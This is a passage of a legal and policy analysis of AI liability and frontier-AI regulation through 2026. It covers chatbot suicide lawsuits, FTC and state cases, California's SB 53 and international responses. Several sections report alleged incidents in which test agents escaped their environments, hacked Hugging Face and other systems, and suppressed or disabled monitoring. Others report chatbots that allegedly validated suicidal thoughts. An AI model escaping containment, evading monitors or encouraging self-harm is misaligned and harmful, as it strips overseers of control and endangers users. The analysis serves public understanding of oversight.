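The US National Academies' 2025 report *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* found that biological design tools could help design simple things such as toxins but not a new virus from scratch, and that turning a design into a working agent still required laboratory work. The finding about viruses needed updating by September 2025, when researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University announced that they had used AI to design complete, working viruses that infect bacteria. Designing a virus that spreads among people is much harder.

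The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also covers chatbots. It came out in February 2026, the same month as the results of the laboratory trial. More than 100 experts contributed to it, and 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU nominated members of its advisory panel, according to its chair's page (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). It finds that general-purpose models can write laboratory instructions and help users troubleshoot experiments. Inside Privacy's summary, *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, notes that substantial uncertainty remains about how much this raises the real risk, because producing a weapon is still difficult in practice.

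Governments may know about plots that these reviewers could not see. In October 2026 the head of MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence agency, warned that AI could change the threat from biological weapons. EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026) also reports that Britain's AI Security Institute found that models were better at answering biology questions but still struggled to design a plasmid, a small loop of DNA, from start to finish.

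## The record of consumer-harm enforcement

AI is not publicly known to have helped cause mass casualties in a CBRN attack, but many families blame chatbots for a death or injury. By 1 December 2026, California courts were coordinating 33 lawsuits against OpenAI, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Few cases against AI companies have reached a judgment, so the record is mostly allegations, settlements and orders that companies agreed to.

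### What a plaintiff or agency has to prove

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices. To prove deception, the FTC must show that a company's claim or omission was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that mattered to their decision. It doesn't have to show that the company meant to deceive. According to the law firm Reed Smith, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid, and benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh that injury.

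Because both tests include the word "likely", the agency can act before anyone is hurt. In practice, agencies usually learn of a problem from people it has already affected.

State laws are similar. Under the Florida statute cited in the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably, to their detriment. It is unfair if it conflicts with established public policy and is also either unethical or seriously harmful to consumers. The state can seek up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, meaning one where the company should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. The FTC has weaker financial powers. It usually can't fine a company for a first violation of Section 5, and in 2021 the Supreme Court ended the main way it had recovered consumers' money.

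Product-liability law requires a defect and an injury that the defect caused. Florida argues that ChatGPT's design is defective because the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect and because its dangers outweigh its benefits. To support the second argument, the state cites OpenAI's own warnings about human extinction. Florida also argues that a safer design was feasible. Its separate failure-to-warn claim concerns what OpenAI told users about the risks.

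Causation is often the hardest part to prove. Suppose a depressed man talks to a chatbot for months and then takes his own life. His family has to show that a design feature, such as the chatbot's tendency to agree with him, was a substantial factor in his death. The company can point to his illness, other influences and each time the chatbot suggested a helpline.

Some states have also passed laws specifically for chatbots. Under California's SB 243, which covers companion chatbots, a plaintiff has to show that the operator left out a required safeguard and that the plaintiff suffered an injury as a result.

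None of these legal tests depends on the model's size, training compute or score on an evaluation of dangerous abilities. A start-up that runs a companion app on a small, freely downloaded model can lose the same kinds of cases as OpenAI. A company's size matters only indirectly, because a company with more users may commit more violations and so owe more in penalties.

### False claims about AI products

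In September 2024 the FTC announced cases against five companies under the name Operation AI Comply. Three involved schemes that promised people easy income with the help of AI. The FTC alleged that customers lost at least $25 million to one of them, Ascend, and more than $15.9 million to another, FBA Machine. These were conventional frauds that used AI as a selling point. The FTC said another company, DoNotPay, had advertised a "robot lawyer" without testing whether its work matched a lawyer's. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000.

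The fifth case, against Rytr, is the most relevant to general-purpose models. Rytr sold a writing assistant that could turn a few words of input into an unlimited number of customer reviews. The FTC alleged that this was unfair and that Rytr had given its customers the means to deceive people. Two Republican commissioners dissented, objecting that the complaint alleged only possible injury to consumers and gave too little weight to the tool's benefits.

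One of the dissenters, Andrew Ferguson, later became chairman. On 22 December 2025 the FTC voted 2–0 to set aside the Rytr order, concluding that Rytr had not violated Section 5 and that the order therefore unduly burdened AI innovation, contrary to President Trump's AI policy.

The FTC's new leadership still pursues false advertising. In April 2025 it brought a case against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate, although it was only 53% accurate in testing. But the agency's attitude to tools that customers misuse has changed. In the set-aside order, as quoted by Reed Smith, the FTC said it is "plainly wrong" to call a product inherently deceptive when it has a legitimate use that helps consumers. Every general-purpose model has such uses. The FTC could still act against a developer that knew, or had reason to know, that a particular customer would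 use its product to break the law.

Texas settled a similar case in the same month as Operation AI Comply. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold hospitals a system that summarised patients' records, and advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. The state's attorney general alleged that this figure was probably inaccurate, and did not have to prove that a patient had been harmed. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty, but agreed that for five years it would explain how it calculated such figures and tell customers about known risks.

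In September 2025, the FTC ordered seven companies that offer companion chatbots, including OpenAI, Meta and Character Technologies, to explain how they tested and monitored the chatbots' effects on children. It issued the orders under its power to conduct studies, so it did not accuse any company of breaking the law, but it could still bring enforcement actions based on what it learns.

### The cases against Character.AI

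Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI, a service that lets users talk to invented characters. In October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, which owns the service, along with the company's founders and Google. She alleged that the company had designed the service to make children emotionally dependent on it.

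In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of the claims in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* to proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. She also declined, at that stage, to hold that a chatbot's output is speech protected by the First Amendment. Both rulings helped later plaintiffs, because strict product liability applies only to products and a free-speech defence could have ended the case early.

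The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, as did families in Colorado, New York and Texas. They did not disclose the terms. No jury decided whether the chatbot had caused the boy's death, and the judge's early rulings don't bind other courts.

That month Kentucky also sued Character Technologies. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) calls it the first state action against an AI chatbot.

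### The families' suits against OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that ChatGPT had validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denied liability in November. It argued that he had been at risk for years before he used ChatGPT, that he had bypassed its safeguards in violation of its terms, and that the chatbot had urged him more than 100 times to seek help.

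The later suits cover more kinds of harm. The parents of the woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT effectively practised medicine without a licence, according to Law360. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* describes the case of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon whose father is suing in San Francisco. In his son's conversations with ChatGPT, the father found that a philosophical idea about human flourishing came up 32 times in three sessions. He believes these conversations convinced the boy that someone of his character was bound to suffer.

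Some plaintiffs never used the product. A woman whose stalker had talked to ChatGPT sued OpenAI in April 2026, alleging that the company knew he was dangerous, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*. OpenAI replied that it had kept improving how ChatGPT responds to signs of distress. A bystander like her can't easily argue that the company's advertising misled her, so she has to rely on product liability or negligence. She must also address the fact that another person chose to harm her.

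### The states' suits against OpenAI

On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. The suit's ten counts include unfair, unconscionable and deceptive practices, negligence, defective design, fraud and public nuisance. All but the fraud count also name the chief executive, Sam Altman. ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO* reports that the state cites Adam Raine's death and the alleged use of ChatGPT by the man accused of a mass shooting at Florida State University. Florida's attorney general had opened a criminal investigation of the company in April.

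Much of Florida's case compares OpenAI's advertising with its conduct. The company told parents that ChatGPT "helps keep teens safe by default", but the state alleges that the company rushed out its GPT-4o model without enough safety review. Florida also alleges that ChatGPT starts collecting data from children under 13 before they or their parents have seen any terms of service. Florida pleads this as a violation of state law, although the underlying parental consent rules are federal.

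On 12 June, New York's attorney general served OpenAI with a subpoena on behalf of 42 states (Harvey, 2026, *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*). OpenAI said it would respond "constructively" (Fortune, 2026).

Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate lawsuits against OpenAI on 14 October. The states share lawyers, and their complaints contain long identical passages, according to Bernard and Hendrix. They allege that OpenAI made itself look safer than it was by citing its non-profit origins and promising to spend more computing power on safety research, a promise they say it broke. They also accuse it of designing ChatGPT to flatter users and imitate emotion so that people would keep using it. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that Arizona also alleges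 ChatGPT sometimes discourages teenagers from telling their parents or friends what they have told the chatbot.

OpenAI responded that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections", that no system can be perfect and that it wants to work with the states on policies for the whole industry. According to company figures reported by Levy, teenagers spend an average of less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, and nearly nine in ten teenage users use it for learning, information, skills or productivity. Averages are weak evidence against these allegations, which concern a small number of vulnerable users who talked to the chatbot for very long periods.

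The newsletter Platformer's report *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) predicts that OpenAI will argue in court that ChatGPT's output is protected speech and that the people harmed were in crisis before they opened the app. It also notes that seven of the eight attorneys general are Republicans. Many more states support the wider investigation, so partisanship probably explains which states sued first better than it explains the complaints.

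California took a different approach when it sued OpenAI on 16 November (ABC News, *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards*, 2026). Its case mainly concerns models that OpenAI was still testing. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that in July 2026 hundreds of AI agents escaped a test environment and spent about two and a half days attacking Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. It also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

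California sued OpenAI under its unfair competition law and the law of public nuisance, which covers harm to the community as a whole. The state alleges, in part, that OpenAI misled the public by promising secure test environments and constant monitoring. A general consumer statute can therefore apply to a model that no consumer has used, if the company has made public claims about how it develops its models.

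### Speed, money and changes to products

Families have sued faster than states have.

| Event | Legal action | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Sewell Setzer's death, February 2024 | His mother's suit, October 2024 | 8 months |
| | Kentucky's suit against the same company, January 2026 | 22 months |
| Adam Raine's death, April 2025 | His parents' suit, August 2025 | 4½ months |
| | Florida's suit, June 2026 | Almost 14 months |
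| Florida State University shooting, April 2025 | Florida's suit, June 2026 | 13½ months |
| Attack on Hugging Face, July 2026 | California's suit, November 2026 | About 4 months |

Though short for litigation, these delays are long compared with the time a model stays in use. OpenAI removed GPT-4o, the model central to Florida's case, from general use in ChatGPT in February 2026, almost four months before the state sued. A judgment could take years more. The states that sued Meta in 2023 over the design of Facebook and Instagram settled in August 2026. At the same pace, the October suits against OpenAI would end in 2029.

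The publicly known amounts recovered from AI companies so far are small. DoNotPay paid $193,000, Pieces and Rytr paid nothing, and the Character.AI settlement amounts are secret. State lawsuits against OpenAI are too recent to have produced any money.

Judging by the cases against Meta, the amounts could become much larger. Its settlement with the states is worth up to $18 billion. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* reports that a New Mexico jury imposed $375 million in civil penalties on Meta for telling the public that its platforms were safe for children, and that a judge later ordered another $567 million in relief. New Mexico's law allows at most $5,000 per violation, so the jury must have counted at least 75,000 violations.

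The same calculation applies in Florida, where the state says tens of thousands of ChatGPT's users are under 13. If a court counted 20,000 of these children as one wilful violation each, the maximum penalty would be $200 million. The Florida Attorney General says OpenAI is worth more than $850 billion, so the company could easily pay that amount. If the court instead counted a million users misled by the advertising, the maximum would be $10 billion. Judges have wide discretion and rarely impose the maximum, but how they count violations may matter more than the penalty for each one.

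Companies have changed their products more than the payments suggest. OpenAI announced parental controls a week after the Raines sued and launched them that September. Bloomberg Government's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025) reported that California's attorney general then said he was "encouraged" by the company's response. OpenAI added a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August 2026. Character.AI went further and, in November 2025, stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters.

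It is hard to say how much of this the lawsuits achieved. Character.AI announced its ban a year after Garcia sued, but only seven weeks after the FTC began its inquiry and about two weeks after California's governor signed SB 243. Bad publicity may have mattered as much as any of them. Companies also change their products before anyone sues, and Bloomberg Government reports that some have revised their policies to prepare for possible investigations. If such a revision prevents an injury, no case follows, so a count of cases understates what the law achieves.

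The count also leaves out people who were hurt and never sued. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users at the time, that was about 1.2 million people a week. Most of them were probably in distress before they opened ChatGPT, and it may have helped some. But we can't tell from the 33 coordinated lawsuits how many people's distress it worsened. A family may never see the conversations, or may not want to make them public in court.

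### Chatbot rules that apply before an injury

Economic theory favours liability for most consumer injuries, because the company can pay and the victim can sue. This reasoning applies poorly to a child's suicide, because damages can compensate the parents for some of their loss but can't restore the child's life. The parents may also not learn of the danger in time. According to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Continues Fight to Protect Children* (2025), a bipartisan group of attorneys general wrote to OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other companies in December 2025 to demand stronger safeguards for chatbot users. Iowa sued OpenAI ten months later.

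California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, makes some safeguards mandatory for companion chatbots. It covers chatbots that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, but not those that only provide customer service. To offer a companion chatbot, an operator must have a protocol for preventing it from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and must publish that protocol on its website. The protocol must include referring users at risk to a crisis service. If a reasonable person might take the chatbot for a human, the operator must make clear that it is not.

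When operators know that a user is a minor, they must also remind the child at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human. They must take reasonable steps to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images. Because these duties depend on the operator knowing that the user is a minor, a child can avoid the protections by entering a false date of birth. Florida's complaint relies on the same weakness in OpenAI's age checks.

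SB 243 sets duties in advance, but enforcement mostly comes after someone is injured. An injured person can sue for an injunction, legal fees and either actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The operator doesn't need a licence, and no official tests the chatbot before release. From July 2027, operators must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how often they referred users to crisis services. These reports will cover people who never sue, though a high number of referrals could mean either that many users are in distress or that the chatbot detects distress well.

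New York has had a similar law since November 2025. Only its attorney general can enforce it, and the penalties are up to $15,000 a day. The states are also asking courts for preventive orders under older statutes. The eight states that sued in October want penalties and changes to ChatGPT, and they also want to bar OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure that those models share human values. That would be a very broad remedy for misleading advertising, and a judge may well find that it goes beyond the alleged violations.

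### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The European Union has rewritten its product liability law to clearly cover software. Directive 2024/2853 applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026, and it replaces a 1985 directive that left the status of software in doubt. The new directive defines software as a product whether it runs on the customer's device or on the company's servers, so chatbots and other AI systems of any size are covered. Free, open-source software is exempt if its developer supplies it outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product is still liable for the software's defects.

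Liability is strict, so the injured person has to prove only a defect, damage and a causal link. Damage includes death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and the loss of data not used for work. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or the law requires. When judging this, a court must consider how the product's ability to keep learning affects its safety. A manufacturer can also be liable for a defect that an update introduces after the sale.

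The rules on evidence may help claimants most. If the claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. It must also presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The company can then try to rebut the presumption.

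A family like the Raines would still have to show that ChatGPT probably contributed to the death, but they would not have to explain how the model produced each reply. The Directive excludes purely financial loss, so it doesn't help someone who has only lost money through bad tax advice. It also doesn't provide for punitive damages or civil penalties. The old rules will still govern products already on the market on 9 December, although a substantial software update after that date can count as a new product.

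## How the frontier rules have worked in practice

The frontier rules have a much shorter record than consumer law. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and the European Commission gained its powers to enforce the AI Act against general-purpose models on 2 August. New York's and Illinois's laws don't take effect until 2027. The tightest restrictions on any frontier model in 2026 came first from its developer and then from the federal government, which had promised to deregulate.

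### California's first year

Anthropic has written a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet SB 53, and both Anthropic and OpenAI publish long safety reports with their new models. They published such reports before the law required them, so the documents alone don't show that SB 53 changed much.

Other duties have produced no public record so far. Developers report incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, which must produce a yearly report with anonymised totals starting on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm ZwillGen. Until then, outsiders can't tell how many reports the office has received.

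Within six weeks of California's AI safety law taking effect, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking it. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a software-writing model and the first it had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its own framework. The framework required special safeguards to stop such models from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project said that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

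OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work alone for long periods. It conceded the framework's wording was ambiguous but said the safety report for GPT-5.3-Codex had clarified it. The company believed the model lacked this autonomy but admitted it had no definitive way to measure it. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the framework didn't look ambiguous to him.

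The dispute shows a weakness in a law that lets companies write their own rules, since a developer can draft a vague condition and later choose the reading that suits it. If OpenAI's reading amounted to a change to the framework, the company had to publish and justify that change, and a sentence in one model's safety report might not satisfy that requirement. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

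Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged breach especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little. He summarized the requirement as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it.

### The attack on Hugging Face

California acted openly against OpenAI after a much more serious event. On 21 July the company announced that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face. Several state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI on 4 August, complaining that it had never confirmed that its supposedly isolated test environment was actually isolated (Iowa Department of Justice, 2026).

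California opened a formal investigation and served a subpoena at the end of September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Attorney General Rob Bonta also said his team was looking "very closely" at Anthropic (Cheng, *Rob Bonta*, 2026). Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November.

Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that California Attorney General Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. OpenAI responded that every major AI laboratory has identified the same problem, and that it had published technical and independent reports about it. But Bonta alleges in the complaint that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages,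 and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

SB 53's incident clause fits this attack badly because it counts loss of control of a model only if someone dies or is hurt, and the agents attacked computers. *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI* (Lecher, 2026) explains that Bonta relied at least partly on the state's unfair competition law, which covers unfair, unlawful or fraudulent practices. Another part of SB 53 may fit better. It penalises a large developer for breaking its own policies if they are in its published framework, and the complaint alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies.

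The clause on deception may also matter. According to Boone, OpenAI disclosed in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Lawyers could dispute whether this met the clause's conditions, such as a materially higher catastrophic risk.

In August, OpenAI said that California should amend SB 53 to "expand safeguards", according to *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026). It had opposed the original law, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI made the request while it was under pressure over the attack, and a stricter law would also bind its competitors, so the request doesn't prove that the company has changed its mind.

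### Europe, New York and Illinois

Most leading Western developers signed the EU's Code of Practice a year before anyone could enforce the Act against them. The Commission's first list of signatories, in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which covers weapons risks. Meta refused to sign, but it still has to comply with the Act and show in some other way that it does.

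The Commission's AI Office can now demand documents and test models itself. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is greater. For a company with yearly revenue of €50 billion, the limit would be €1.5 billion, whereas SB 53's maximum is $1 million per violation. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. As of early December 2026, the Commission had held these powers for only four months, which is too short a time to judge how strictly it will use them.

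New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois law take effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), and Illinois's framework and audit duties follow a year later.

### Mythos and the federal response

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of its new Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of flaws in major operating systems without human help, according to CSIS. A software maker can repair a flaw it learns about, but an attacker who finds the flaw first can use it against computers running that software. No official could have ordered the restriction under SB 53, because the law gives the state no power to stop a release.

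After the White House had spent more than a year opposing AI regulation, its chief economic adviser, Kevin Hassett, said it was studying an order that would let companies release such models only after the models had been "proven safe". That would have gone further than the vetoed SB 1047, which left developers to decide whether to release a model.

The government then expanded its testing. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which was called the US AI Safety Institute until the Trump administration renamed it, already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to evaluate their models before release. It made similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing the total to five leading American developers. The agreements let CAISI assess a model's abilities and what they mean for national security, but they are not a licensing system.

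The executive order took longer and came out weaker. A draft in May would have given the government 90 days to examine a model. President Trump cancelled a signing planned for 21 May because he disliked the text. "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," he told reporters, adding that he didn't want to get in the way of that lead, according to Fortune (2026). A consultant cited by the news site PPC Land attributes the delay to industry pushback, including from the investor David Sacks, who had advised the White House on AI.

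Trump signed the order on 2 June without a ceremony. Its title was "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security", and its aims included reducing burdensome regulation, according to EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026). The review window had shrunk to 30 days, and companies could choose whether to take part.

PPC Land calls the logic of the June order "structurally identical" to that of Biden's Order 14110, because both aim to let the government see powerful models before the public does. But the two orders differ in force. Biden's order compelled companies to report, and used a published compute threshold to decide which companies had to.

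By early August officials had completed the voluntary scheme and met Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to review it. *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026) reports that companies can submit advanced models for testing up to 30 days before release. The scheme's threshold is classified, so the public can't check whether it depends on training compute, test results or both.

The government did use compulsion once. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the voluntary order, it issued an export-control directive that blocked people who were not US citizens from accessing Mythos and Fable, the version with stronger safeguards. CSIS describes the directive as based on citizenship, so it would have shut out a French engineer in California as well as one in Paris.

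The directive's ban on foreigners using Fable evidently did not last long. In November Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and said that anyone could use it, which would be hard to reconcile with a continuing ban. Mythos 5.2 is still restricted, but Anthropic now decides who gets it.

### The White House Accord

In the summer, attention moved from how people might use models to incidents that models had caused during tests. Besides the attack on Hugging Face, Meta disclosed its own incident, and Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models had reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission.

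On 29 September President Trump and the heads or senior executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is the administration's name for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. (Later official statements list SpaceX, which owns xAI.) Amazon and Microsoft were not among them. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of protection that each company should set up:

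- controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep the model from hacking other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and the company fixes the problems it finds;
- an outside auditor or evaluator that also checks the controls;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

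The accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. The text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

In October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to lead the government's work on AI. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs it. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chairman who dissented in the Rytr case, is a vice chair, so the head of the main federal consumer-protection agency also helps oversee the promises about frontier models. The task force has to reconcile "fiercely divided Cabinet factions", according to *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026).

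On 3 December the task force and the six companies announced their first deadlines. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

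On paper, outside audits are the accord's largest advance on state law. According to CSIS, lawmakers in California and New York removed requirements for outside evaluation from their bills before enacting them. Illinois kept its audit requirement, but companies don't have to begin audits until 2028. If they honour the accord, they will have auditors a year earlier. But Illinois also requires developers to publish a summary of each audit, and the deadlines announced in December don't include a date for publishing anything.

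### Reacting to ability

Officials responded to Mythos because of what it could do, not because of the amount of computation used to train it, and they didn't wait for an attack. This supports the argument that tests of ability should decide which precautions a model needs.

The case is a weaker argument against compute thresholds as a first filter. Anthropic's spending makes it very likely that SB 53 already covered the company, but the statute mainly required disclosure. The law lacked a rule for what should happen after a test revealed a dangerous ability. A government that reacts only to demonstrated ability also has to rely on someone to run the test and report the result, as the developer did in this case.

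Mythos also alarmed the White House because of its ability to aid cyberattacks, while the case for frontier rules rests mainly on biological weapons. Order 14110 covered both but put biological weapons first. Mythos provided no new evidence that a novice could make a pathogen.

Cyber ability is easier to demonstrate than biological weapons ability, because a tester can give the model real software and check each flaw it reports. Researchers studying biological weapons have to rely on substitute tasks, and even the laboratory trial with 153 novices was inconclusive. The novices also struggled to carry out instructions by hand, a step that isn't needed when a model finds software flaws by itself.

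Hacking and new pathogens also call for different precautions. Restricting a hacking model for a few months gives software makers time to repair flaws, which they can find with the same model. A delay does less to protect people from a new pathogen, because developing and distributing a vaccine usually takes much longer than repairing a program. The Mythos episode is therefore good evidence for testing models before release, but it doesn't establish how much weight lawmakers should give to CBRN risk.

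### Whether voluntary steps are enough

*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety with the accord. Events in 2026 partly support this view. Anthropic held back a valuable product although no regulator could have forced it to, and five developers agreed to government testing. Voluntary promises can also take effect quickly. The accord's first deadlines fall about three months after the signing, while Illinois gave companies almost eighteen months to prepare for audits.

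Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the accord but called it only "a start". Every voluntary step depends on a company's consent, and one developer's caution is weak evidence of what a competitor would do with the same model. Basu also describes a New York Times report, published on the day of the accord, that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is right, executives could also dismiss warnings from a new internal team, unless the auditor and the board committee can insist on changes.

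Bargaining can also weaken a scheme before it begins, as the cut from 90 days to 30 shows. The accord also doesn't help with a developer that hasn't signed it, including any foreign company that publishes a model's weights.

The American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, takes a position between self-policing and detailed regulation. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point, because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can. Such a law holds companies to their own safety commitments. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex shows that this achieves little when the commitment is vague, but without SB 53 the Midas Project could not have alleged a breach of a frontier law.

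On this record, voluntary steps work while a company wants to cooperate, and the case for a legal duty is that it would also bind companies that don't. A law requiring the accord's outside audit, with a deadline and a published result, would add little to the six signatories' costs because they have already promised to hire an auditor. It would matter most for a developer that refused to sign or a signatory that wanted to ignore its auditor's findings.

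## Where the two kinds of rule overlap and where they leave gaps

A legal duty binds an unwilling company only if its wording covers what the company or its model did. The table applies SB 53 and consumer-harm law to six invented cases involving similar events, and the last column shows how the EU AI Act treats each case.

| Case | California SB 53 | Consumer-harm law | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
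| A small companion app encourages self-harm | Exempt: the model is too small | Good fit, but cause is hard to prove and the company may have no money | Normally exempt from the systemic-risk rules |
| A frontier chatbot does the same | Applies to the developer, but the death is not a catastrophic risk | Same claims, and the company can pay | A death is reportable |
| A gunman consults a frontier chatbot before shooting 12 people | Same as above | Possible, but the gunman's own crime stands in the way | Reportable if the chatbot contributed |
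| A developer misstates its weapons safeguards | Violation, even without an injury | Violation if the claim mattered to consumers | Fines for misleading the Commission |
| A frontier model gives expert help in a biological attack that kills 80 | Catastrophic, but the duties are mostly to disclose and report | Only after the deaths, with a dispute over cause | Duty to reduce the risk beforehand |
| A small open-weight model gives the same help | Exempt: the model is too small | Very weak | Applies only if the Commission designates the model |

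Whether SB 53 covers a case depends on the compute threshold, the three listed kinds of conduct, the single-incident rule, the minimum harm of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, and the exclusion for public information. Consumer-harm law has none of these tests, but it requires that a consumer was misled or treated unfairly, or that a defect or carelessness caused an injury.

### Encouragement of self-harm

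Suppose a start-up runs a companion app on a free model as small as the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. A user says he wants to hurt himself, and the app encourages him. Training such a model takes less than 1% of SB 53's compute threshold, and the start-up's own fine-tuning adds little, so SB 53 does not apply, whatever the app says.

Consumer-harm law fits this case much better. If the user lives in California, SB 243 required the start-up to have a protocol on self-harm, and he can sue if the lack of one injured him. If the start-up advertised the app as safe, the state can sue for deception without proving that the app caused the injury, which a product-liability suit would require. Even a family that wins may collect little, because a start-up with $200,000 in the bank can't pay a $5 million judgment. Inability to pay is usually an argument for frontier rules, but here it limits what an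 ordinary consumer claim can recover.

Suppose a frontier chatbot encourages a user's suicide in the same way and the user dies. SB 53 applies to the developer, but one death is far below its casualty threshold, and the state can't add up similar deaths because the threshold applies to a single incident. Encouraging a suicide also isn't among the crimes SB 53 lists, which are murder, assault, extortion and theft, because California treats it as a separate crime.

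The family's lawyer could make only a weak argument under the rule on reporting incidents. In AGORA's copy of the statute, a developer must report any loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury, with no minimum number of victims. The statute doesn't define loss of control, so the lawyer could argue that a chatbot was out of control if it didn't follow its developer's instructions about suicide. But the company could still correct the chatbot or switch it off, and even if the argument succeeded, the only result would be a report to the Office of Emergency Services.

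The family has the same consumer-law claims as against the start-up, but this company can pay. A large developer has probably also made more public promises about safety, which a state can compare with the developer's conduct.

### A shooting

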